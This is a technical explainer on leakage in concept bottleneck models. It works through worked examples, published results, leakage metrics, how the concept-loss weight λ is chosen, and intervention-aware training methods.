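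*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the general reason why joint training can store extra information in the concepts. The concept loss requires each unit to predict its concept, but it doesn't stop the unit from containing other information.

The head in this example has to be flexible because the label alternates between 0 and 1 as the output rises. With two concepts, a linear head is enough. Havasi and colleagues describe a classifier of cats and dogs with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. For a cat, g might give fur a probability of 0.95 and tail 0.90, and for a dog, fur 0.90 and tail 0.95. A head that subtracts tail from fur and multiplies the result by 100 gets a score of +5 for cats and −5 for dogs, so it gives the right animal a probability above 99%. Once a person confirms both concepts, the difference is zero and the head gives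 each animal a probability of 50%. Havasi and colleagues point out that a person would need to know this concept predictor in depth to understand why a slightly lower probability of fur changes the prediction from cat to dog.

### One knee finding at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues tested how much extra information real models carry. They trained models on the knee x-rays (OAI) with only one of the ten findings in the bottleneck, taking each finding in turn. For comparison, they gave a label head the radiologists' recorded value of the same finding. The joint models used λ = 1, as in the 2020 study. The table gives the error (RMSE) of the predicted grade, averaged over five runs.

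| Model | Lowest error with one finding | Highest error with one finding | Average over the ten findings | Error with all ten findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Head given the true values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one finding is almost as accurate as a joint model with ten. A head given the true value of one finding had an error of 0.80, while the joint model with one finding had an error of 0.44, about the same as the standard model's in the 2020 study. The single number in the joint model's bottleneck must therefore contain a lot of information about the grade that the finding itself doesn't.

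This set-up makes leakage more likely than in an ordinary model. A single finding leaves much of the grade unexplained, so extra information is more useful. The concept loss also has one term instead of ten, so the same λ gives it less weight. Margeloiu and colleagues report only the error of the grade in this test, so their results don't show whether the number still estimated the finding well or had become mostly an estimate of the grade.

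With all ten findings, leakage can add much less, because the true values already predict the grade with an error of only 0.16. The joint and sequential models have a much higher error of 0.42, mainly because g predicts the findings imperfectly.

The sequential models' error is close to that of the head with the true values, but it is never higher and averages 0.05 lower. So about a fifth of the joint models' advantage over that head appears even when the label loss cannot affect g. One possible reason is that g predicts findings on a continuous scale. A predicted bone spur value of 1.4 may contain more information about the state of the knee than a recorded value of 1.

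Margeloiu and colleagues also used a method that attributes a prediction to its inputs to compare which concepts influenced the predicted species on the bird dataset (CUB). They measured how well these attributions agreed with those of a head that received the true concepts. The R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. So the joint head differed more from the head given the true concepts in how it relied on them, although attribution methods are imperfect.

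They conclude that independent training may be the only regime under which people can interpret the concepts, predict the label from them and correct them usefully. The caption of their corrections plot mistakenly states that joint and sequential models respond better than independent ones. Their text and the 2020 results it cites state the opposite.

In another test, they mapped which parts of a photograph affected the concept "wing pattern", and found that the whole bird did under both joint and independent training. Joint training can't be the only cause, because g never receives the label loss in independent training. A plausible cause is that concept values are assigned per species, so any cue to the species helps to predict the wing pattern.

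### Leakage without joint training

Training g without the label doesn't remove leakage if the head trains on g's soft outputs. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. A head given the true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy, but a sequential model, whose head trained on g's soft outputs, reached 69%.

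g only had to learn to give every image a low probability for both concepts, but the probabilities still varied with the shape of the digit, and the head learned a pattern in them. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary between "present" and "absent". The probability therefore preserves some information about where the image lies among the others. The output for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

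A second experiment used synthetic data with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The boundary between the two labels cut across the regions belonging to each concept.

| Input to the final classifier | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, with a sigmoid | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, as unbounded outputs | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

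The concept predictor, trained only on the concepts, had only mildly transformed the two features, so most of their information was still available to the head. The sigmoid compressed the outputs and made some of this information harder to use. Based on such results, Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even if the predicted probability of increased tremors is a good predictor of Parkinson's disease, tremors themselves may not be.

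Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts. Each one recorded which side of a random plane through pixel space an image of a 0, 1, 6 or 7 lay on. With 100 such concepts, the true binary values predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and the soft predictions did so with 92%. They take the 78% as a sign that hard concepts can also carry more information than intended. Under the definition used here, however, only the 14-percentage-point difference is leakage, because the 78% comes from the true values. Thresholded predictions can still leak through their mistakes. If g misses a concept mostly in malignant lesions, a head trained on those predictions can learn that "absent" is a slight sign of malignancy.

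Joint training makes the problem worse, because the label loss can change g to encode any information that helps the head predict the label. In another synthetic task from Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent concepts were present. They trained a joint model on only two of the concepts and measured its AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). The joint model had an AUC of 0.999 for the label, compared with 0.875 for a head given the true values of those two concepts.

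The outputs for the two remaining concepts explain the difference. Each predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75 and still predicted its own with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. Even when the model had all three concepts, each output predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65, although the concepts were unrelated in the data. Missing concepts therefore increase leakage but aren't necessary for it.

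Mahinpei and colleagues added a unit with no assigned concept, hoping it would take over the missing concept. But its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across repeated runs, and the two named units still carried some of the missing information.

An independent head can't learn any of these codes, because it trains only on true concepts.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define two scores that compare how much information the predicted and true concepts carry. Both use entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a variable is, and mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

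CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The score is the information the predicted concept adds about the label beyond what the true concept provides, as a share of the label's entropy. In the four-value example, the label's entropy is 0.69 nats. The true concept provides 0.19 nats of information about the label and the predicted concept provides all 0.69, so the score is 0.50/0.69, or 0.72.

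The interconcept leakage score does the same for a pair of concepts i and j:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

This score is positive if two predicted concepts are more closely related than the true ones. It would detect the leakage in the task with a missing concept, because both outputs carried information about that concept and so became related. Parisini and colleagues average each score over all concepts or pairs of concepts.

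To check whether these differences matter in practice, they compare the scores with an intervention loss, which is the accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts minus the model's accuracy after a person has corrected every concept. The table shows three pairs of joint models, which they chose because the two models in each pair had nearly the same accuracy. In all three datasets the true concepts determine the label, so a head trained on them reaches 100%, and the last column is 100% minus the intervention loss.

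| Dataset | Concepts | λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy before correction | Intervention loss | Task accuracy after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 | 100% |
| TabularToy | Logit | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 | 70% |
| dSprites | Logit | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 | 100% |
| dSprites | Logit | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 | 86% |
| 3dshapes | Soft | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 100% |
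| 3dshapes | Soft | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 | 33% |

TabularToy is a version of the three-concept task above, and the other two datasets are computer-generated images of simple shapes. In the last pair, both models are perfect before correction, but replacing six correct predictions with their exact true values leaves one of them right only a third of the time. Each row is a single trained model, so the table shows that such differences can occur but not how common they are.

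The four-value example suggests how two equally accurate models can respond so differently to concept corrections. If g swaps 0.1 with 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.9, both accuracies stay at 100%. But the head then associates values near 0 with label 1 and values near 1 with label 0, so correcting the concept reduces accuracy to 20%. The intervention loss rises from 0 to 0.6, while the leakage score stays at 0.72. The swapped code has a higher concept loss, 0.43 nats instead of 0.19, but with λ = 0.01 this adds only about 0.002 to the joint loss. Training therefore barely favors the original code over the harmful one.

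The original code also shows that a model can leak even when its intervention loss is zero. After correction, the model is right 80% of the time, exactly as accurate as a head trained on the true concept. Parisini and colleagues argue more generally that a poor response to correction reliably indicates leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out.

Across many joint models, the concepts-task score correlated with the intervention loss, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84 depending on the dataset. The correlation was 0.72 on CUB and lowest on HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images. The interconcept score usually correlated somewhat less strongly. The models differed in λ and in whether they used probabilities or logits, and both choices can also change the scale of the predicted concepts, which affects corrections by itself. The correlations therefore support using the scores as warning signs,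 but they don't show that leakage causes all of the harm.

Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. They trained soft joint models on five datasets at three values of λ each, with complete and incomplete sets of concepts. Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. A linear head that was too simple for the task raised leakage in seven of nine comparisons. When the head is too simple, g can compensate by putting the combinations that the head can't compute into the concept values.

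Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different measure, I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the label that the predicted concepts add once all the true concepts are known. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then subtract the second's label loss from the first's. In the four-value example the result would be 0.50 nats, exactly the label loss that the code saves. Most of their tests use synthetic data in which they control the amount of leakage. The estimate fell as they reduced the leakage, but on the smallest datasets it was sometimes negative, even though the true value can't be.

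The two approaches disagree when the concepts are complete, meaning that the true concepts determine the label. Nothing can then add information about the label, so the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero for every model. This applies to CUB with its 112 per-species concepts and to all the models in the last table, including the one that fell to 33%. The concepts-task score considers one concept at a time, so it can still detect that a probability for "black wing" carries more information about the species than the true value of that concept does. This makes it the more useful warning about corrections on such datasets. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues only measures whether the model uses information that the whole list of concepts leaves out.

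### Is leakage harmful when concepts are missing?

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. A joint model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

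Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do this but argues against trying to eliminate it. A model restricted to an incomplete set of concepts loses accuracy, and he argues that people are unlikely to adopt a model that loses much. So the missing information has to reach the head, and the aim should be to control how.

He calls leakage benign if two conditions hold. Both apply when each concept's representation has one part that a correction replaces and a residual part, R, that it leaves unchanged. The first is sufficiency, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), which means the residual parts carry nearly all the information about the label that the concepts omit. The second is localization, which requires the replaceable part of each concept to give the head about as much information on the label as the true concept would.

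To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss to the joint loss, computed with every predicted concept replaced by its true value. With an ideal head, the lowest value of this term is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The data fix H(Y | C), so lowering the term means putting more of the information about the label that the concepts lack into the residual, which is the first condition.

The term doesn't guarantee the second condition. In the four-value example, g could output a clean 0 or 1 for the concept and also output an unnamed number equal to the label. The label loss after correction would be zero, but the head could copy the unnamed number and ignore the concept, so corrections would have no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training will avoid such solutions because networks tend to learn simpler ones, and using a true concept value that is already available should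 be simpler than having g encode the same information again elsewhere.

His experiments on CUB with 22 concepts support it. Three designs that leak heavily hardly responded to corrections under ordinary joint training, but all three responded when trained with the extra term. One of them, the hybrid model with 500 unnamed units, was more accurate after some corrections than the independent model was after all of them, so it must have used information outside the 22 concepts.

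He also compared which inputs had the five largest weights for each species in the linear heads. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two independent models trained with different random seeds. Without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people should call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid. One answer is that the comparison ignores most of the hybrid's inputs, and five hundred small weights can together affect a prediction more than five large ones. The hybrid is also more accurate than the independent model, so the two must differ in some way that the comparison may not capture.

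Another of his results weakens the case for using corrections as a test of interpretability. He trained a network with no concept loss and, in the extra term, overwrote 22 of its units with the true concept values. The network learned to respond to corrections, but before correction those units predicted the concepts with an average AUC of only 81%, compared with about 94% for the independent and hybrid models. A model can therefore use corrected values well even when its own values predict the concepts poorly.

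Parisini and colleagues raise a related objection to concept embedding models, one of the designs that Espinosa Zarlenga cites as both leaky and responsive. For each concept, these models compute two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects one of the lists, but doesn't erase other information about the image, which both lists can carry. In models trained on CUB and TabularToy, the list that matched the true concept value also carried more information about the label than the other. A correction can then improve the prediction by selecting the more informative list, even if the head makes little use of the concept itself. Parisini and colleagues did not find this effect on their other three datasets.

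The defence of leakage fails for the ordinary joint model, which has only one number per concept. A correction replaces the whole number, so no residual part is left to hold the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga's own results on the animal dataset AwA2 show the effect. With only nine of the 85 attributes and the extra loss term, joint models with soft concepts were more accurate than independent ones before correction, but their accuracy fell as he corrected concepts. The defence also assumes that the concepts are incomplete, which is false on the full CUB set, where the true concepts determine the species, and nearly false on OAI.

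The defence is stronger for models that keep the extra information in separate units, although even these may need more than the extra loss term. On SUN Attributes, which has 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the residual units during training. He did this to stop the models from memorising the images and to make the head rely more on the concepts. He leaves open two risks that he considers legitimate. Leakage can make corrections much less effective when the data change, and it can help the head exploit chance associations in the training set.

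Separate units also leave the model's answers partly unexplained. In the cancer example, they would let a doctor correct the tumour grade without erasing the signs of spread, but the doctor still couldn't see from the list of concepts that the model had found those signs or based its recommendation on them. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete set of concepts, whether it leaks or not. This is true of explaining the correct label, but the model's own answer can still be fully explained if the model is independent and uses hard concepts. Such a model computes its answer from the listed values alone, so a person who sees them can work out why it gave that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

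## How is the concept-loss weight chosen?

Developers choose λ, the weight on a joint model's concept loss, by training the model with several values and comparing the results, because no formula gives the right value. Their choice depends on which values they try and what they measure, and it partly determines how much the model leaks.

### Why values of λ differ between papers

The same λ can have very different effects because papers define the concept loss differently. Koh and colleagues sum the losses of all the concepts, so on the bird dataset (CUB), which has 112 concepts, λ = 0.01 gives the average concept loss a total weight of 112 × 0.01 = 1.12. A paper that averages the losses instead would need λ = 1.12 for the same effect. The table converts some published values into total weights.

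| Source and dataset | λ | Total weight if the losses are summed | Total weight if they are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, OAI | 1 | 10 | – |
| Koh and colleagues, CUB | 0.01 | 1.12 | – |
| *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, CUB | 1 | 112 | 1 |
| Parisini and colleagues, CUB | 0.001 to 10 | 0.112 to 1,120 | 0.001 to 10 |

The formulas in the last two papers have a single loss covering all the concepts, and this loss could be a sum or an average. Common machine-learning libraries average by default. If *Assessing Reliability* also averaged, its λ of 1 has almost the same effect as the 0.01 used by Koh and colleagues. If it summed the losses, its weight is a hundred times larger than theirs.

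The label loss and the concept loss can also be on different scales. On CUB, a model that gives all 200 species the same probability has a label loss of ln 200 = 5.3. If it also gives every concept a probability of 0.5, its summed concept loss is 112 × ln 2 = 78, ignoring any extra weight on rare concepts. With λ = 0.01, the concept term is 0.78, or about 15% of the label loss.

On the knee x-rays (OAI), both losses are squared errors, but Koh and colleagues rescaled the findings to a standard deviation of 1 and left the grade on its scale from 0 to 3. With λ = 1 and the errors of their joint model, the concept term is about 10 × 0.543² = 2.9, which is 17 times the label loss of 0.418² = 0.17.

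Other training details also change the effect of λ. Koh and colleagues weight the concept losses on CUB to compensate for rare concepts, so a paper that omits this step uses a different loss even if its λ is the same. They train the CUB models with stochastic gradient descent, where a larger λ produces larger steps and partly acts as a higher learning rate for the concept predictor g. They train the knee models with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying both losses by the same number makes almost no difference and only their ratio matters.

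Symbols vary between papers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses β for the concept-loss weight, λ for the size of the value that a concept unit should take (+λ if a binary concept is present and −λ if it is absent), and γ for the weight on a penalty for deviating from that value. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* uses γ for the weight on the label loss.

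### The selection rule of 2020

Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 on OAI and λ = 0.01 on CUB because these weights gave the highest validation task accuracy among joint models with high concept accuracy. They did not say how high concept accuracy had to be, so another team could follow the same rule and choose a different weight.

Under this rule, concept accuracy only has to meet a minimum requirement. Where a lower λ improves task accuracy, the rule favours the lowest λ that still meets the requirement. On OAI, they also used task accuracy to choose which version of each model to keep, taking the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error on the grade.

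The rule does not account for interventions. On CUB, interventions did not improve the joint model chosen with this rule, and Koh and colleagues did not report whether a larger λ would have helped. Interventions worked better when the head received probabilities instead of logits, but Koh and colleagues kept λ at 0.01 for that model, which had a task error of 22.4%. The sigmoid changes how strongly the label loss affects g, so the best λ for probabilities may be different. A joint model with probabilities might therefore reach a lower task error with another λ.

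The joint knee model whose error rose slightly after correction had λ = 0.01. With λ = 1, the same corrections reduced the error substantially.

A weight of λ = 0.01 was too small on OAI, although the concepts on CUB stayed accurate at the same value. A likely reason is that the label loss itself helps g predict the per-species concepts on CUB, but does less for findings recorded per image. The scale of the losses doesn't explain the difference, because with the errors above, λ = 0.01 makes the concept term about 17% of the label loss on OAI, close to the 15% on CUB. This comparison is rough, since the OAI figure uses errors after training and the CUB figure uses losses before it.

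### The trade-off between the two errors

The frontier is the set of best combinations of task error and concept error that models can reach. Koh and colleagues found little trade-off between the two errors on OAI, but on CUB a low enough λ reduced task error and raised concept error.

A larger λ doesn't always make the concepts more accurate. On CUB, the task and concept errors were both lower at λ = 0.01 than under sequential training, which is the limit of joint training as λ grows. So reducing a very large λ can lower both errors before the concept error begins to rise.

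A sweep over λ can also miss good compromises. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe the joint loss as a linear scalarization, which means that it combines several objectives into one weighted sum. Suppose that training could produce three models with these losses:

| Model | Label loss | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Neither A nor C beats B on both losses. But B has a lower weighted sum than A only if λ is above 1.67, and a lower sum than C only if λ is below 0.6. No λ satisfies both conditions, so searching a finer grid of weights would not find B. The model with the lowest sum switches from A to C at λ = 1. A sudden change between neighbouring values of λ could therefore reflect the shape of the frontier, though it could also come from unstable training.

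A joint model can heavily favour label accuracy over concept accuracy. On CUB, the joint model of Kalampalikis and colleagues classified 73.8% of the birds correctly, close to the black-box model's 74.9%, but predicted only 80.9% of the concept values correctly. Most of the 112 concepts are absent from any given photograph, so a predictor that always answers "absent" might do about as well.

The image features can't be the main reason for the low concept accuracy. With the same frozen image network, a hard model that predicts each concept partly from the previous ones reached 94.2% concept accuracy, although its task accuracy was only 67.0%. Adding a side channel to the joint model raised its concept accuracy to 82.8% and its task accuracy to 74.4%. Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest that the side channel makes training easier by removing the trade-off between concept and task accuracy.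 The gain in concept accuracy is small, and most of the gap between the joint model and the hard model remains.

### When λ is too small

Accuracy before correction may not reveal that λ is too small. Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task with two concepts, where the label is 1 if at least one of them is present. With λ = 1, a joint model with soft concepts had almost the same concept accuracy as an independent model with hard concepts, but its probabilities for the first concept varied with the second concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of these probabilities resembled that of the label more than that of the concept. Models that leaked more responded worse to corrections.

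*Assessing Reliability* reports a more extreme failure on computer-generated images of coloured shapes. Ten binary concepts describe the shape and its colour, size and position, and the label is one of five classes that depend on shape and colour. For each of three concept-loss weights, the researchers trained five joint models that differed only in their random seeds.

They then combined the concept predictor of one model with the label head of another. If the predicted concepts have their intended meaning in every model, this swap should make little difference. They also ran each head on the true concepts, which is the same as correcting every concept.

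| λ | Task accuracy | Task accuracy after swapping | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |

At the two lower weights, the models classify almost every image correctly, but their accuracy falls to 23% or 34% when someone corrects the concepts. Guessing among the five equally common classes would give 20%. Both models also predict concepts less accurately than a predictor that always answers "absent". That predictor would be right 60% of the time, because every image has exactly one shape, colour, size and position, and therefore four of the ten concepts.

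Swapped accuracy varied widely at the lower weights, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to each model learning its own arrangement of the concept values, which sometimes suits another model's head by chance. The change occurs somewhere between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but we can't tell from three weights exactly where it occurs or how abrupt it is.

On CUB, *Assessing Reliability* tests only λ = 1. Swapping reduced the joint models' accuracy by half a percentage point, and their heads classified 99.5% of the birds correctly when given the true concepts. A joint model can therefore respond very well to a full correction. But the accuracy of these models before correction was 70.7%, about seven points below that of the 2020 joint model with probabilities. The training settings also differ, so λ may not be the cause.

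### When λ is too large

Parisini and colleagues trained joint models with six to nine values of λ per dataset, repeating each setting on five different splits of the data. Leakage fell as λ rose, then levelled off above zero. Models with logits and models with probabilities both leaked heavily at low λ, but raising λ reduced leakage less in the models with logits.

Above a λ of roughly 10, training could fail in two ways. On TabularToy, the synthetic task with three concepts, only three of the five runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in models with soft concepts rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues conclude that each type of model has its own range of suitable weights. The model leaks more below this range, and training often fails above it.

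The TabularToy failures probably come from optimising two losses with very unequal weights at the same time. The concepts are sufficient, because a head trained on the true concepts is always right on this task. A large λ doesn't rule out a good head in principle either, since sequential training corresponds to an infinite λ and still fits its head to the label. If only very unequal weights give acceptable concepts, developers can avoid the problem by training g first and freezing it.

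No weight works well when important concepts are missing. Parisini and colleagues found that task accuracy fell at high λ when the concept set was incomplete. At low λ it stayed about as high as with the complete set, but only because the models leaked. Shin and colleagues found no weight between 0.01 and 5 at which corrections reduced the joint model's error on the SkinCon skin images. A label head that was too simple also caused extra leakage, which a high λ usually failed to remove.

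### Adaptive weights and conflicting gradients

Some methods adjust the balance between the losses during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts concepts from images and text together. It multiplies the concept loss by

λ × (running mean of the label loss) / (running mean of the concept loss)

With λ = 1, the two terms then have about the same size throughout training. Their balance also stays the same whether developers sum or average the concept losses. With 112 concepts, the sum is 112 times larger than the average, but its multiplier is 112 times smaller. A value of λ is therefore easier to transfer between datasets with different numbers of concepts.

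But two losses of equal size can have gradients of very different sizes, and the gradients determine how g changes. The multiplier can also shrink while the concepts are still inaccurate. If the label loss falls to 0.01 while the concept loss is still 0.5, the multiplier with λ = 1 is only 0.02, so the concept loss loses influence. Developers still have to choose λ, and the method adds a second weight for a penalty on leakage. The method multiplies this penalty by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over training, so that it doesn't interfere with early concept learning.

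The hybrid procedure in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness* changes the balance in one step, by adding the label loss halfway through training and lowering the learning rate. The first half gives g accurate concepts to start from, but λ is fixed in the second half, so a small value can still let the label loss distort them.

Other methods change the update instead of the loss weights. When a network learns several tasks at once, a step that lowers the average loss can raise the loss on one task. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduces a method that searches near the average gradient for an update that reduces this conflict. Searching over millions of network weights would be slow, so the method solves an equivalent problem with one unknown per task.

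For example, suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of the label loss is (3, 0) while that of the concept loss is (−1, 1). A small step against their average, (1, 0.5), lowers the label loss but raises the concept loss, because the dot product of (1, 0.5) with the concept gradient is −0.5. A small step against (0.6, 1) lowers both losses, because its dot products with the label and concept gradients are both positive, at 1.8 and 0.4.

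In a joint model, such a method could keep the label loss from making the concept predictions worse, but only when some available update improves both. The method is also designed to reach a minimum of the same overall loss as ordinary training. If leakage lowers that loss, as it does in the four-value example, training still favours leakage even when the updates conflict less. Developers would still have to choose the concept-loss weight.

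### A procedure for choosing λ

These results support comparing weights by how the model responds to corrections as well as by its accuracy. Developers first need reference points. Parisini and colleagues recommend training label heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one, and training a network without concept supervision. If even a flexible head is much less accurate than this network, the concepts are probably incomplete, and changing λ won't fix that. A sequential model is a useful third reference because it shows roughly what joint training should approach at very large weights.

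The next step is to train joint models with weights on a logarithmic grid, such as λ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 when concept losses are averaged. In the sweeps above, behaviour changed over factors of ten, so a linear grid would use most of its models to test similar weights. Developers can add values between two neighbours if a result changes sharply there, and extend the grid if the best value is at one end. Each weight needs several random seeds, because at high weights some runs fail and others succeed. Logits and probabilities need separate sweeps.

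Developers can then compare each model's task accuracy, concept accuracy and task accuracy after correction on validation data. Concept accuracy should include a measure that gives present and absent values equal importance, so that a predictor that always outputs "absent" doesn't score well.

A full set of correction curves can take a long time to compute when there are many concepts. But a model's accuracy after every concept has been corrected doesn't depend on the order of the corrections, so developers can find it by running the head once on the recorded concepts. They can then reject weights at which this accuracy is well below that of a head trained on the recorded concepts. The remaining models still need full curves, because some joint models get worse after a few corrections even if they recover later.

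The choice among the remaining weights depends on how often people will correct the model. Suppose one weight gives 80% accuracy before correction and 85% after it, and a larger weight gives 78% and 95%. If people correct a share p of cases, and those cases are typical, the accuracies are (80 + 5p)% and (78 + 17p)%. The larger weight is better when people correct more than one in six cases. Selecting by task accuracy before correction would favor the smaller weight even if people corrected every case.

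When two weights give similar curves, the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues can help to choose between them, since a model can respond well to correction and still leak. The scores for individual concepts also show which corrections are riskiest.

This comparison needs data that the models haven't trained on. Koh and colleagues retrained their CUB models on the training and validation photographs after choosing the settings, which left only the test set for checking corrections. Developers who do the same can make the comparison before retraining, but the final model may store different information in its concepts even with the same λ. Holding back a small part of the validation data would let them check how the final model responds to corrections, but would leave slightly less data for training.

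## Can a changed training procedure give both accuracy and responsiveness?

The head of an ordinary joint model never trains on the values that a person inserts, whatever λ is. Several methods change the training procedure so that a model is accurate before correction and still responds well to it. In the earlier example with two concepts, independent training gave 70% accuracy before correction and 100% after, while sequential training gave 90% both times. An ideal method would give 90% before and 100% after.

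### Simulated corrections during training

During training, one method gives the label head f a mixture of predicted and true concept values, choosing between them at random for each concept in each training example. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced this step and tested different probabilities on the bird dataset (CUB). A common choice is to use the true value with probability 0.25.

In the two-concept example, a head that follows concept 1 is right 90% of the time, and one that follows the concept predictor g's value for concept 2 is right 70% of the time. With hard concepts, the head can't distinguish a corrected 1 from a predicted 1. Randomly correcting a quarter of the values of concept 2 during training makes 77.5% of them right, which is still below 90%, so the head keeps following concept 1.

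A changed training procedure can give both accuracy and responsiveness when the concepts are soft, because g predicts 0.7 or 0.3 for concept 2, while a corrected value is exactly 1 or 0. Suppose a linear head computes the score w₁(c₁ − 0.5) + w₂(c₂ − 0.5). Sequential training gives weights of about 4.4 and 4.2. When the two concepts disagree, concept 1 contributes 2.2 to the score and a corrected concept 2 contributes 2.1 in the other direction, which is slightly too little to change the label. When training includes random corrections, the best weights are about 4.5 and 6.1. A predicted concept 2 then contributes 1.2, which is less than concept 1's contribution, but a corrected one contributes about 3 and determines the label.

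| Training of the label head | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correcting concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 100% |
| Sequential | 90% | 90% |
| Random corrections, hard concepts | 90% | 90% |
| Random corrections, soft concepts | 90% | 100% |

The method in the last row depends on g's probabilities showing uncertainty when its predictions may be wrong. If g gives a wrong concept a probability of 0.99, the head can hardly distinguish it from a corrected value. The head may also learn little from random corrections on images that g has already fitted, because most of the predicted values are already close to the true ones.

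In a joint model with one number per concept, random corrections also weaken the label loss's effect on g. A corrected value is a constant, so no label gradient passes through it. If each concept is corrected with probability 0.25, it receives a quarter less label gradient on average, which is similar to raising λ by a third.

Training with random corrections keeps the model responsive to corrections but doesn't prevent leakage. In the earlier example, g encoded the label in four different probabilities for one concept, and this code lowered the joint loss when λ was below about 2.7. With random corrections, this limit falls only to about 2.0, because the code still helps in the three quarters of cases without a correction. However, a flexible head that also trains on exact zeros and ones reaches 80% accuracy after correction, the most that the true concept allows, even with the swapped code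 that previously led to 20%.

### Concept embeddings and intervention-aware losses

Concept embedding models, for which this step was designed, can leak more information. Their head receives a mixture of each concept's "present" and "absent" vectors, p̂ĉ⁺ + (1 − p̂)ĉ⁻, where p̂ is the predicted probability. On CUB, each vector has 16 numbers, so the head receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

Parisini and colleagues found more label information in the vector that matches the true concept value, a pattern they call "alignment leakage". Simulated corrections probably cause it. When a correction sets p̂ to 1, the formula passes only ĉ⁺ to the head, so the label loss trains only that vector. A good correction curve may then reflect the better-trained vector rather than the head's use of the concept.

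Singhi and colleagues compared concept embedding models with independent models. On CUB, accuracy averaged over the sequence of corrections was 90.1% for the embedding model and 94.8% for the independent model. On the animal dataset AwA2, the averages were almost equal (99.2% and 98.9%). On the CelebA faces, the embedding model averaged 49.5% and the independent model 35.0%, probably because the embedding model's vectors supply information that the eight CelebA concepts omit. The models differ in both the form of their concepts and their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random corrections.

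Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term, which corrects every concept at once, tests simulated corrections more directly. It made three leaky designs responsive on CUB, but it didn't make the soft joint models responsive on AwA2. Simulated corrections therefore seem to work best when the model can keep information that a correction doesn't erase.

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) criticises purely random corrections, since a person would normally correct the most useful concepts first. Its intervention-aware models learn which concept to correct next while they learn to predict the label. For a simulated sequence of T corrections, the label part of their loss is

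[L_Y(f(ĉ), y) + γ^T L_Y(f(c̃), y)] / (1 + γ^T)

Here ĉ contains the values before correction and c̃ the values after T corrections. Because γ is at least 1, mistakes after more corrections count for more. For example, with γ = 1.1, the loss after correction has 62% of the weight after five corrections and 87% after 20. The full objective also contains the concept loss and a loss for the choice of concepts, each with its own weight, so developers have to choose γ and a second weight in addition to λ.

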